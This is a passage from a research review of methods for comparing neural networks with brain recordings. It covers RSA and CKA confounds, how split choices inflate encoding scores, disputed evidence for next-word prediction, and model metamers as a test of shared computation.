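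| Added mark | Patch of 5 × 5 pixels | Single pixel |
| Basis for the mark's position | Macaque RDM | Hierarchy of categories |
| RSA score compared with ordinary network | No significant difference (p = 0.38) | No significant difference (p = 0.65) |

The macaque result is partly circular, because the researchers used the macaque data to place the patches. With eight positions on a plane, they could adjust 16 coordinates to reproduce only 28 distances. One could object that no natural confound would fit so well by chance.

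The human experiment answers this objection. The researchers placed the pixels by hand, without looking at the brain data. They put pixels for people and animals closer to each other than to pixels for inanimate objects, and pixels for faces closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. Five such arrangements matched the ordinary network's score on average, while random positions scored significantly lower. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could therefore produce a similar score. This fits Mehta and Bonner's finding that training on a few broad classes is enough to match the later visual areas.

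However, a non-significant difference does not prove that two scores are equal. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had used the same set of pictures, and the noise ceiling in their study was very low, which makes models hard to tell apart. Dujmović and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments do not show that confounds caused any published result. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they argue that confounds are likely, since networks with high RSA scores fail to reproduce the results of most psychological experiments on vision. This is a good reason to suspect confounds, but only experiments that remove a particular confound can show whether it caused a result.

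### Is the geometry the representation?

Someone could reply that the shape and texture systems do represent the first four pictures in the same way, because a representation consists of its relations to other representations. If this view, which philosophers call holism, is right, a high RSA score can't be misleading about similarity of representation, because similarity means matching distances.

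Philosophers argued about this before RSA existed. In the 1990s, Paul Churchland proposed comparing two people's concepts by their positions in a space of neural activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons, so there is no common space. Laakso and Cottrell then suggested comparing relative positions within each space, an idea that RSA inherited. Fodor and Lepore were not satisfied, because a dog could have the same position in two people's spaces even if they thought of it quite differently. One person might represent it as small in size and medium in speed, and the other as low in usefulness and medium in furriness.

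Holism does not help with the modulation effect. Even if the shape and texture systems represent the first four pictures alike, they represent the marble, walnut, banana and branch differently. A holist can therefore say that two systems match on a given set of stimuli, but would need to test other stimuli to say that they match in general. Holism also does not address which features a brain region uses, which is what most neuroscientists want to know.

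Two systems can also get a high similarity score when they share only their strongest features. Suppose both represent whether an object is alive, with a difference of 10 between living and non-living things, and each has a different second feature that varies by only 1. The shared feature adds 100 to the squared distance between a living and a non-living thing, while the second feature adds at most 1, so the RSA score will be close to 1 whatever the second features are. This is a realistic worry because networks tend to represent easily learned features more strongly than difficult ones, as *Representation biases* (2025) describes. Two people's brains can also match closely on strong features and differ in others, so a network that reaches a noise ceiling based on agreement between people may have matched only the strong features.

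### Different distances with the same function

A low score is ambiguous too, since two systems can do the same job even if the distances between their responses to different stimuli don't match. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with four model neurons that represent a direction. Each neuron responds most to its preferred direction. Its response falls with the cosine of the angle from that direction and is zero at 90 degrees and beyond.

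In one network, four neurons respond to stimuli from the north, east, south and west respectively. A stimulus from the north produces the responses (1, 0, 0, 0), one from the east produces (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The squared distance between the responses is 2 for all six pairs of stimuli.

In another network, the preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, to north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. North produces (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and east produces (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). The squared distance is 1 between neighbouring directions and still 2 between opposite ones. Linear CKA between the two networks is 0.82, yet a later stage with suitable weights can recover the direction perfectly from either.

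This happens because the neurons' responses can't go below zero. Because of this cut-off, rotating the preferred directions around the compass does not simply rotate the activity patterns. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove more generally that if a stimulus set has a symmetry, such as every direction being equally common, shifting a code along that symmetry does not affect performance on any task that respects it, provided the readout shifts too. But the distances between activity patterns stay the same for all possible stimuli only if the shift rotates or reflects those patterns.

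With more neurons of the same tuning width, the effect fades quickly. For n neurons, where n is a multiple of four, the similarity between two stimuli can vary by up to

Δ = (2/n) tan(π/n)

which is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. Brains have far more neurons than that, but the number that matters is how many respond to any one stimulus, so narrow tuning brings the effect back. Training can also reduce the effective number. In some of the simulations, 15 neurons gathered into four groups with the same preferences, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

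The researchers also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The preferred angles varied at random from network to network. The further apart two networks' preferred angles were, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91), but the accuracy of the reproductions was unrelated to the preferred angles (a correlation of 0.03).

This confound probably matters most for artificial stimuli, such as lines at evenly spaced angles. Photographs are mostly the right way up, and a network that treats upright objects differently is not performing a task with rotational symmetry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that distances in standard vision networks also depend on an image's rotation, but they don't claim that this is irrelevant to what those networks do.

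### How much freedom a linear network has

Symmetries are a special case of a wider freedom, which Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly for networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear steps. Such a network turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Take any invertible matrix Q, and change the weights to QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹. The output is then

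W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

so the network does exactly what it did before. But the hidden activity is now Qh, and the similarity between two hidden patterns h and h′ changes from hᵀh′ to hᵀQᵀQh′. In general this leaves the similarities unchanged only if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which means that Q is a rotation or reflection. With other choices of Q, and with further freedom in how the network handles input that is irrelevant to the task, the hidden patterns can take almost any arrangement. Braun and colleagues gave one network hidden patterns that formed the shape of an elephant when plotted, and it still solved its task.

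Networks with the same hidden patterns can also perform different tasks, because their output weights can differ. RSA on the hidden layer therefore does not show whether two networks perform the same task unless something restricts the weights.

One such restriction is to minimize the sum of squared weights. All networks that solve a task under this restriction share the same set of similarities, which depends only on the training data. The same is true if the hidden activity and the output weights are kept small instead, but the resulting similarities are generally different. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get an imperfect score if they satisfy different restrictions.

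Noise in the weights might lead real networks to have small hidden activity and small output weights. Suppose a single hidden unit has to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1, so its incoming weight a and outgoing weight b must satisfy ab = 1. If the weights fluctuate at random, b multiplies any error in a, and the hidden activity, which equals a, multiplies any error in b. The expected error therefore grows with a² + b², which is about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, but only 2 when a = b = 1. Braun and colleagues prove that resistance to noise in the weights favours solutions with small hidden activity and small output weights. Neither resistance to noise in the input nor good performance on new data forces a network into such solutions.

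They also changed the hidden activity of a non-linear network without changing its predicted class for any training image. The network had 1,024 hidden units and classified handwritten digits. After the change, its hidden activity for 1,024 of the digits together formed a picture of two elephants.

Synapses in the brain are noisy, so brains may be subject to the same pressure towards small values. If a brain region and a network both satisfied the same restriction, their RSA score would give some information about what they compute. The theory allows for this possibility but does not establish that any part of the cortex satisfies the restriction.

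Regression does not avoid this problem. In simulations with linear networks, how well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on the type of solution each network used, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Layers that kept irrelevant information about the input were the best predictors because they contained all the information needed to predict the other layer.

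### When single units carry meaning

Rotation is the only kind of change that is harmless under both of these theories. Suppose a layer has two units, and the words "bark" and "growl" produce the patterns (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each unit responds to one word, and the squared distance between the patterns is 8. Rotating the patterns by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). The second unit now responds equally to both words, but the squared distance is still 8. An RDM based on Euclidean distance is therefore the same whether each unit responds to one stimulus or to a mixture. The correlation distance can change under rotation, because it subtracts each pattern's average over the units.

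According to Schütt and colleagues, leaving out the roles of individual neurons makes it possible to compare different animals, or a brain and a network. The full set of distances, once corrected for noise, still captures the information any linear readout could obtain. If the next layer can adjust its weights, it can completely undo a rotation.

This argument is good for questions about what information a region contains, but weaker for questions about how the region works. A neuron receives input from only some of the neurons in the previous region, so what it receives depends on whether "bark" activates one of its inputs or is spread over thousands. This difference also matters for interpretability research that tries to assign a meaning to single units. A layer's match to the brain on Euclidean RSA is no reason to think that its individual units resemble individual neurons.

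Ridge regression does not test this either. Rotating a network's units rotates the regression weights in the same way, so the predictions and the penalty on the weights stay the same.

### Eight measures and opposite rankings

The choice of measure adds to the ambiguity from the stimuli and the networks. Yang and colleagues scored their 12 audio language models against EEG on eight measures. One dataset came from 49 people who had listened to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. These are the results for five of the models, using each model's best layer.

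| Model | Spearman RSA | Rank of 12 | Linear CKA | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.203 | 1 | 0.201 | 9 |
| Granite-Speech | 0.195 | 2 | 0.223 | 6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.185 | 4 | 0.179 | 12 |
| Llama-Omni | 0.177 | 6 | 0.278 | 2 |
| Ultravox 8B | 0.138 | 12 | 0.281 | 1 |

Across all 12 models, the rankings by Spearman RSA and linear CKA have a correlation of −0.60, so models that do well on one measure tend to do badly on the other. In the second dataset, with 19 listeners, the correlation is −0.71. The measures probably disagree because they are sensitive to different properties of the representations. Noise in the EEG is an unlikely cause, because each measure ranks the models nearly the same way on both datasets (0.95 for Spearman RSA and 0.94 for linear CKA).

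Even a small change in method can change how models rank. When Yang and colleagues compared the RDMs using Pearson instead of Spearman correlation, Audio-Flamingo-3 moved from eighth place to first on the *Alice* data.

Only seven of the eight measures are distinct. The RV coefficient, an older measure from statistics, gives exactly the same values as linear CKA for every model, because the two have the same formula once the data are centred. Anyone who counted how many measures favoured Ultravox would therefore count this one twice.

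Part of the disagreement may come from a bias in CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that ordinary CKA barely changes when researchers shuffle real neural data so that responses no longer match their stimuli, but that a corrected version detects the difference. The bias is larger with fewer samples. For two unrelated sets of random numbers with 20 equally variable dimensions each, linear CKA is about 20/(n + 20) for n samples, which is 0.29 for 50 samples and 0.09 for 200.

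In Yang and colleagues' study, each of the model's audio tokens is one sample, so a model that divides the sound into fewer tokens has fewer samples and could get a higher CKA for that reason alone. A test against shuffled data showed that every score was higher than chance, but this does not make the scores of different models comparable, because the chance level may differ between models.

Researchers can test a measure before relying on it by running a model recovery simulation, which *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) calls the gold standard. They generate artificial data from each model in turn and check whether the measure identifies the model that produced the data. The simulation by Nili and colleagues, in which Spearman correlation ranked two simplified models above the true one, was a test of this kind. For comparisons between networks and brains, most such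 tests have used network activity without noise, which makes the right model easier to identify than it is with real recordings.

Another approach, taken by Acosta, Conwell and colleagues, is to judge measures by how well they reflect the known anatomy of the cortex. First-order measures, which relate activity patterns to each other directly instead of through distances, gave the most consistent results across people.

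### Stimuli that pull models apart

Researchers who use RSA have a reply to most of these criticisms, and Dujmović and colleagues accept much of it. They say they are criticizing the conclusions people draw from RSA, not the method itself. An early version of their preprint, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (2022), adds that a correct model has to reproduce the distances between the brain's responses, so researchers can use RSA to reject models even if they can't trust it to select one. This asymmetry is useful, although noise complicates even a rejection, as do the feature proportions that reweighted RSA adjusts.

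The most effective remedy is to choose stimuli for which the candidate models make different predictions. In the earlier example, the walnut is close to the marble in shape and close to the branch in texture. If a brain region's response to the walnut is much closer to its response to the branch than to its response to the marble, the region cannot be using elongation alone. The first four pictures could not have revealed this, even with more volunteers.

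That works when researchers already suspect a particular confound. Otherwise, they can search for pictures that two networks treat differently, without knowing which features cause the difference. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte call these pictures "controversial stimuli". But such a search separates only the models it includes. If all the candidates use texture and the brain uses shape, the pictures that best separate the candidates may provide little evidence about shape.

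Models that differ in design and training can get similarly high scores against the same brain data. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched three-second videos. A family of video models called V-JEPA 2 scored highest overall on both RSA and regression. But for most brain regions, several models with different designs and training goals scored within the margin of error of the best one. On regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better, so the test could not distinguish between them.

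Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. They computed the RSA score between a region in one person's brain and each of 19 visual regions in another person's brain. The resulting profile of scores shows, for example, whether the region resembles its neighbours more than distant regions. They computed the same kind of profile for the network layer that best matched the region, and correlated the two profiles. The brain profiles were very consistent from one person to another, but many of the top-ranked models failed to reproduce them, and models with equivalent scores on the ordinary test differed sharply on this one.

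Reporting several measures is the easiest remedy to adopt and the least powerful. It can show that a ranking depends on the measure, as it did for the 12 audio models, but measures can agree even when the stimuli are confounded. For the marble, plum, pine cone and branch, the shape and texture systems match closely under both RSA and regression, and researchers would need different pictures to show that the match is accidental.

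## What else can predict brain responses to natural speech?

A neural network may predict brain responses to natural speech well for reasons that have little to do with language. The words come in a set order, and the speaker's pace, the listener's attention and the slow drift of the scanner's signal change along with them. An encoding model can use any of these to predict the responses. Such correlations are harder to remove from continuous speech than from a set of pictures, where a researcher who suspects that shape and texture are correlated can choose other pictures.

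### Sentences from the same passage

Brain activity at one moment tends to resemble activity a moment later, partly because the blood response is slow and partly because attention and equipment drift. Speech has the same property, since neighbouring sentences usually share a topic. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and it can make results misleading when researchers pick their test data at random.

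Suppose a volunteer hears three passages of four sentences each, and one voxel gives these invented responses.

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

A rival model contains nothing about language and receives only a label for the passage each sentence came from. If a random split puts A1, B2 and C3 in the test set, the model predicts the response to each from the average response to the other three sentences in its passage, which gives 8.3, 1.7 and 4.7. These predictions have a correlation of 0.94 with the recorded values of 7, 3 and 6.

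In a contiguous split, the test set is an unbroken stretch, such as the whole of passage C. The training data doesn't include label C, so the model predicts the training average of 5 for all four sentences. This constant prediction explains none of the variance in the response.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tried a model of this kind on the recordings behind one of the field's best-known results. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues had compared 43 models with three sets of recordings, using random splits. GPT-2 XL scored highest, and in one set it accounted for all the variance that was not noise. The sets are fMRI from ten people reading short passages, ECoG from five people reading separate sentences, and fMRI from five people listening to stories, which is the only set that involves speech.

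The rival model gives sentences from the same passage similar lists of numbers, and sentences from different passages lists with nothing in common. In a larger follow-up, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that GPT-2 XL did not significantly outperform it on any of the three sets when the splits were random. They also calculated how much of the language model's success the rival could account for:

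share = [r²(L) + r²(F) − r²(L and F together)] / r²(L)

Here L is the language model, F is the rival, and r² is the variance each explains in test data. If L explains 10 per cent, F explains 9 and both together explain 11, they have 8 in common, so F shares 80 per cent of the variance that L explains. With random splits, this share was over 80 per cent for the passages, over 50 for the sentences and nearly 100 for the stories. With contiguous splits, the rival's score dropped to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score dropped but stayed significantly above zero.

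Random splits raise some scores more than others, which can change which layers score highest. For the passages, GPT-2 XL's middle layers score highest with contiguous splits, but its early and late layers do with random splits. The middle-layer advantage that many studies report is therefore not a product of random splits, which hide it in these data.

### Position, word rate and word identity

Contiguous splits don't rule out other shortcuts. Readers' brains may respond more strongly to the first sentence of any passage, or to any long sentence, and a regression can use these patterns to predict responses to passages it wasn't trained on. Feghhi and colleagues therefore built a rival model for the passages step by step, using contiguous splits throughout. The table shows the percentage of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that this model accounted for in the two reading experiments.

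| Features in the rival | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| … and word vectors that ignore context | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| … and word senses (a computer mouse or a rodent) | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| … and sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

About 10 per cent of GPT-2 XL's score remained in one experiment and 2 per cent in the other. Originally, the model explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variance in language regions, without correction for noise.

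Hadidi and colleagues obtained similar figures with position, word rate and GloVe, an older set of word vectors in which each word has the same vector in every context. Together, these accounted for over 85 per cent of GPT-2 XL's explained variance in the passages. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80 per cent of it in the separate sentences and nearly all of it in the stories, where they also predicted the listeners' responses better than any language model did. Results were similar for three other language models.

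Position and word rate accounted for more than 98 per cent of the untrained networks' scores, which had led some researchers to suggest that the transformer design is itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues explain how a network with random weights can contain this information. Its non-linear steps turn inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. When researchers add up the vectors of all the words in a sentence, these small positive amounts accumulate, so the total reflects the number of words.

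Whether position is only a confound depends on the data. At the start of a story, the fMRI signal rises regardless of what the speaker is saying, so a model can predict this rise without capturing anything about language. When people read the separate sentences, however, activity at many electrodes grows from word to word as they build up the meaning. Position predicts that growth too, so the calculation cannot show whether the language model predicts it from anything more than position. Word vectors that ignore context still represent what words mean. These results therefore mainly weaken the evidence that networks match the brain by combining words in context.

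Schrimpf and colleagues had found that causal transformers predicted the brain better than bidirectional ones, and that models which were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better. Neither finding held up reliably with contiguous splits. The comparison between causal and bidirectional models depended heavily on how researchers turned a sentence into one vector. When Hadidi and colleagues used the vector of the last token, 51 per cent of the comparisons on the passages significantly favoured the causal model. When they averaged or summed over all the tokens, fewer than 10 per cent did. The same doubt applies to Parra's result in favour of causal models, which came from a study with the same numbers of readers and sentences as one of these reading experiments.

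Nastase (2025), reviewing the preprint in *Open reviews*, accepted these corrections but warned against abandoning encoding models altogether. The three sets of recordings are small and unusual, and the link between next-word prediction and brain scores has appeared in much larger samples, including fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have included word rate as a control. Nastase also questioned the choice of voxels. The researchers had selected regions that respond strongly to any real sentence, but an encoding model needs responses that differ between sentences.

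Nastase helped write several of the studies being defended, but Hadidi and colleagues largely agree with Nastase about the scope of their published paper. They found random splits in only one of 28 encoding studies that used other recordings. They also changed their title, from "illusions of alignment" that "emerge" to spurious alignment that "can emerge".

Results from longer stories also raise doubts about what a high score means. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) fitted encoding models to fMRI from people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. Transformers predicted brain activity in all three languages, but neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimension tracked how the scores rose and fell across layers. This conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' finding that intrinsic dimension tracks the scores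 closely in text models, and it leaves a stable correspondence in word meaning as a simpler candidate explanation for the match.

### Activity before the word begins

Neighbouring words are also central to a dispute about prediction. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reports that a word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began, and that this early signal was stronger for words predictable from context. On the predictive account, the signal appears early because the listener's brain has already activated a representation of the expected word.

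The similarity of neighbouring words could produce the same signal. Suppose the vector for "yard" correlates at 0.5 with the vector for the previous word, which correlates at 0.2 with the brain's response to that previous word. Even if the brain predicts nothing and "yard" has no other connection with that response, the vector for "yard" will still correlate with the response at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

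Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the speech audio, which cannot predict upcoming words. They first reproduced both effects in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then ran the same regressions on the narrator's voice, described by its overall loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. A word's vector predicted the sound before the word began, and did so better for predictable words. The podcast audio from the original study gave the same result.

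Even random vectors predicted brain responses, although they only identify each word. A regression can learn from them that "Holmes" tends to follow "Sherlock", and so what the sound before "Holmes" is like.

The original study's researchers had anticipated part of this objection. They removed every pair of words that occurred more than once and still found the early signal with random vectors, which they took as evidence that the brain makes predictions. When Schönmann and colleagues applied the same control to the sound, the effect remained there too. They also subtracted from each word's vector whatever could be linearly predicted from the previous word's vector. This removed the correlation between neighbouring vectors, but the remainder of each vector still identified the word, so the regression could relearn which sounds tend to come before it.

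Defenders of the predictive account can still point out that listeners do predict. People could guess many upcoming words in the podcast, and many studies show that brain responses after a word begins depend on how predictable it was. Schönmann and colleagues don't dispute either point, but they argue that the early signal can't serve as direct evidence of prediction because it would appear with or without it. For the predictive account to pass the test they suggest, a word's vector would have to predict brain activity before the word better than it predicts the stimulus itself. Their MEG data did not meet this standard, but MEG is noisy, so a real effect could fail the test. Less noisy intracranial recordings might pass it.

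In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) used MEG and ECoG and found that the early signal persisted after they controlled for correlations in the stimulus, which seems to favour prediction. They then tested whether the relationship between vectors and brain activity before a word's onset carried over to the period after it. If the brain activates "yard" in advance, the pattern should resemble the one that hearing "yard" evokes. They found no stable overlap, but clear traces of words that the listener had already heard. This counts against the brain activating a word in advance in the same format as when it is heard, though an expected word could have a different pattern. Szewczyk worked on both critical studies, so they are not fully independent.

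In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) calls the stimulus-based explanation the "mirage" pathway. Antonello argues that encoding models are correlational, and that researchers need interventional experiments to establish what the brain computes.

### Features that people can name

Word rate is a nuisance, but researchers can also build a rival from features that a listener plainly needs. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance*, did this for Whisper's encoder, HuBERT and WavLM, using recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine patients who had listened to the podcast. They split the half-hour into five contiguous parts for testing. Their rival combined six groups of features:

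- the spectrogram of the last half second
- patterns of change across time and frequency
- whether anyone was speaking
- phonemes
- parts of speech and grammatical relations
- meaning, in the form of GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions about each word.

Each group had its own ridge penalty, so that a large group could not dominate a small one. Using the same measure as Hadidi and colleagues, the researchers found that the six groups accounted for over 95 per cent of what the networks' earliest layers explained and over 75 per cent of what the last layers explained.

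These figures resemble those for GPT-2 XL but mean something different. If a network matches the brain because both respond to phonemes, the match is legitimate. The result does undermine the idea that the networks succeed mainly through complex features nobody has described. This conclusion needs qualifying, because one group of "interpretable" features, the answers about meaning, came from GPT-4, which is itself a language model.

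Shimizu and colleagues also found that deeper layers gain some information and lose other information. HuBERT's first layer covered 90 per cent of the variance that the spectrogram explained in the brain, but this fell to 61 per cent in later layers. Meanwhile, HuBERT's coverage of the phonemes' contribution rose to 95 per cent. In Whisper, deeper layers lost detail about the last 50 milliseconds of sound and gained information about a longer stretch. The variance that Whisper shared with the half-second spectrogram fell with depth in Heschl's gyrus but rose in the superior temporal gyrus until about layer 16. The two regions may match different depths partly because the superior temporal gyrus combines sound over longer periods.

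Some information about meaning remained after the researchers controlled for sound, phonemes and grammar. In the triangular part of the inferior frontal gyrus, the GPT-4 answers predicted activity that the other five groups did not, and the speech models accounted for about 40 per cent of this extra variance. The amount grew with the size of the network and with the length of audio it received, up to 5 seconds for HuBERT and WavLM and 30 seconds for Whisper. Low-level features depend little on such long stretches, so the growth with audio length makes a hidden acoustic confound less likely.

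Oota and colleagues concluded that speech models lack the meaning that late language regions represent. That conclusion now looks too strong, at least for large models with enough context, but 40 per cent is still less than half. The networks also explained some activity that none of the six groups explained, mainly in the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri. This remainder grew with depth and model size, and nobody has yet identified it. All these results come from nine patients and a single podcast.

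### Two audits with stricter controls

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, tested whether text-based language models could outperform much stronger competing predictors of brain responses. The study used intracranial recordings from film viewers and podcast listeners, and MEG recordings from people listening to stories. The models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

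Jia compared each model's activations with basic stimulus features and with eight kinds of control. Some controls were random numbers with the same dimensions or the same autocorrelation as the real activations. Others were real activations shifted in time, computed from words in the wrong order, or computed with the context reset at every sentence. To pass, the real activations had to predict unseen data better than the strongest control did. Jia also tested whether a model's pattern across electrodes or sensors resembled the brain's and whether removing a property such as surprisal caused a specific loss, and compared the result with the reliability of the brain data.

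None of the 146 combinations of dataset, model and other settings in the final table passed any of these tests, and Jia classifies them all as "control-explained". In most cases, though, there was no match for the controls to explain, because only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive correlation.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) tested eight models on the same three datasets a month later. This time, 67 of 432 combinations passed the predictive test: 38 for the films, 29 for the podcast and none for the MEG stories. The passing combinations included all eight models and early, middle and final layers. Because the combinations reuse the same recordings, the 67 passes amount to far fewer than 67 independent pieces of evidence.

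Averaged over participants, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity was only 0.006 for the films, 0.003 for the podcast and almost exactly zero for the MEG stories. None of these differed reliably from zero. Of the 11,232 scores, 5,541 (49 per cent) were positive, about what one would expect if the scores scattered at random around zero, although Jia describes positive prediction as widespread.

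The models did even worse against the strongest control, with average differences between −0.04 and −0.07. Part of this deficit comes from the method. If the real activations and eight controls were equally good and differed only by independent noise, the real ones would come first in one comparison out of nine, and their average difference from the best control would be negative. Some controls also retain information about the speech, such as activations computed with the context reset at every sentence, which still contain the identity of each word. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also failed to beat four of five kinds of control when Jia compared them one at a time.

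The test of patterns across electrodes or sensors was equally negative. In the film data, the average similarity to the brain's patterns was 0.10 for the models and 0.38 for the best control.

Jia checked that the analysis could find a match when one existed. The analysis recovered a strong artificial signal, and in the film recordings a brain pattern from one session matched the pattern from another session far better than a shuffled version did. But the artificial signal's strength has no equivalent in real recordings, so the check does not show how weak a match would have to be for the audits to miss it. For the intracranial data, Jia also used a single window covering the first second after each word began, which includes the words that follow.

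The podcast recordings were particularly ill-suited to finding shared patterns. When Jia used one listener's brain in place of the model and compared it with another's, the real pattern outperformed the shuffled one in only 50.5 per cent of cases. Electrode positions differ between patients, which makes it hard for any predictor to do well, so a language model's failure on the same recordings is weak evidence against it.

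## What would show that a network and a brain compute alike?

A network could match brain activity better than every rival predictor and still work quite differently from the brain. Better controls can show that a match involves the words or the sounds, but not that both systems go through the same steps. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA cannot show this either. The argument is about image-recognition networks, but much of it also applies to speech.

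### Which part of the activity matters

Grujičić starts from a definition of a mechanism as parts and activities organised to produce the thing to be explained. A model explains a mechanism if its parts correspond to the real parts and the dependencies between them correspond to real causes. The model can leave out a great deal, as "DNA → RNA → protein" omits nearly all the chemistry of protein synthesis but has the right parts in the right order. In object recognition, the parts are representations, so an explanation has to identify which aspect of the brain's activity the later stages of processing use.

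RSA can give different results depending on the distance measure. Suppose a picture of a cat evokes the responses (1, 2, 3) in three voxels and a picture of a chair evokes (3, 4, 5). The correlation distance is 0, but the Euclidean distance is about 3.5. The next stage of processing can distinguish the two pictures if it responds to total activity, which is 6 for the cat and 12 for the chair, but not if it discounts the overall level. A network could match the brain on either measure in a way that plays no part in recognition.

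The choice of distance measure affected the conclusions of an fMRI experiment by Ramírez and colleagues, which Grujičić uses as a case study. The researchers showed participants faces turned to five angles and recorded from the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. They considered two hypotheses, that each neuron there prefers a single view or that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as the left and right profiles. The results favoured the single-view hypothesis when analysed with the correlation distance, but could not separate the two hypotheses when analysed with the Euclidean distance.

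Grujičić concludes that image-recognition networks do not explain how the brain actually recognises objects, because nobody has established which measure is relevant. They also fail the lower standard of showing how a brain could possibly do it, because they do not isolate a possible cause. Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation meets this lower standard. Although highly unrealistic, it isolates one possible cause of segregation by showing that neighbourhoods can separate even if people merely prefer not to be in a minority.

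The conclusion about actual mechanisms is a fair warning against relying on high RSA scores. But although researchers currently have no way to choose between similarity measures, experiments could provide one. Grujičić suggests recording several networks' errors on unusual pictures, such as silhouettes, and checking which measure predicts which networks make similar errors. The claim about possible mechanisms is weaker. Researchers can remove the overall activity level from a network's layer and see whether its accuracy falls, which would show whether that network relies on the activity level. RSA leaves that question open.

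### Useful without being a mechanism

Some neuroscientists would reply that they don't need the network to be a mechanism. Grujičić also describes a view in which networks are "artificial model organisms", used much as laboratory animals are. Researchers change a network's design or training data, see what changes inside it, and then look for the same effect in the brain.

Researchers can also use a network to rule out claims about what is necessary. Keshishian and colleagues' transducer was trained only to turn sound into letters, yet its layers came to encode phonemes and then words. These stages can therefore develop without being built in, whether or not the brain develops them the same way.

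Prediction is also useful in itself, for example in choosing stimuli for an experiment. None of these uses requires the network and the brain to compute alike. To claim that they do, a researcher needs a test that a network with a high similarity score could still fail.

### Noise that a network classifies as words

One such test uses metamers, which are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response in a system. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for networks and presented them to people.

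In an experiment on speech, researchers recorded the activations of one network layer for a two-second clip. Without changing the network, they then repeatedly adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same activations as the clip. The later layers receive only that layer's output, so their activations matched too, and the network assigned the same word to both sounds.

Any speech recogniser has to ignore some differences, such as who is speaking. If a network ignores only what listeners also ignore when recognising words, listeners should recognise the word in the network's metamers, which are sounds generated to produce nearly the same response in the network as the original. The metamers need not sound identical to the original, since a person can notice a change of voice and still understand the word.

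Twenty listeners heard metamers from two speech networks and chose which of 793 words was in the middle of each clip. They recognized markedly fewer words in metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise. Results were similar for ten image-recognition networks. People chose among 16 categories and performed close to chance on metamers from the last layers. Two of those networks ranked first and second on Brain-Score's neural benchmark at the time.

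In vision, people still struggled to recognise metamers from networks given self-supervised training or trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to make it fail, made metamers more recognisable, but those from late layers remained harder to recognise than natural images or sounds. Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people could not recognise. Much of what a network is insensitive to therefore seems specific to that network.

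Feather and colleagues then tested whether a layer's similarity to the brain predicted how recognisable its metamers were. They scored 17 variants of the two speech networks using an encoding model of fMRI responses to natural sounds. Across auditory cortex, the correlation was −0.06, and RSA led to similar conclusions. With 17 networks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. In speech-selective cortex, the correlation was 0.58, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

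A clip and its metamer are almost zero distance apart in the network's RDM for the layer the metamer was made to match. If a listener hears a word in one and noise in the other, the brain's responses to them must differ somewhere. Metamers can therefore reveal a difference between the network and the listener that natural stimuli may never reveal, and researchers don't have to guess in advance which feature is responsible.

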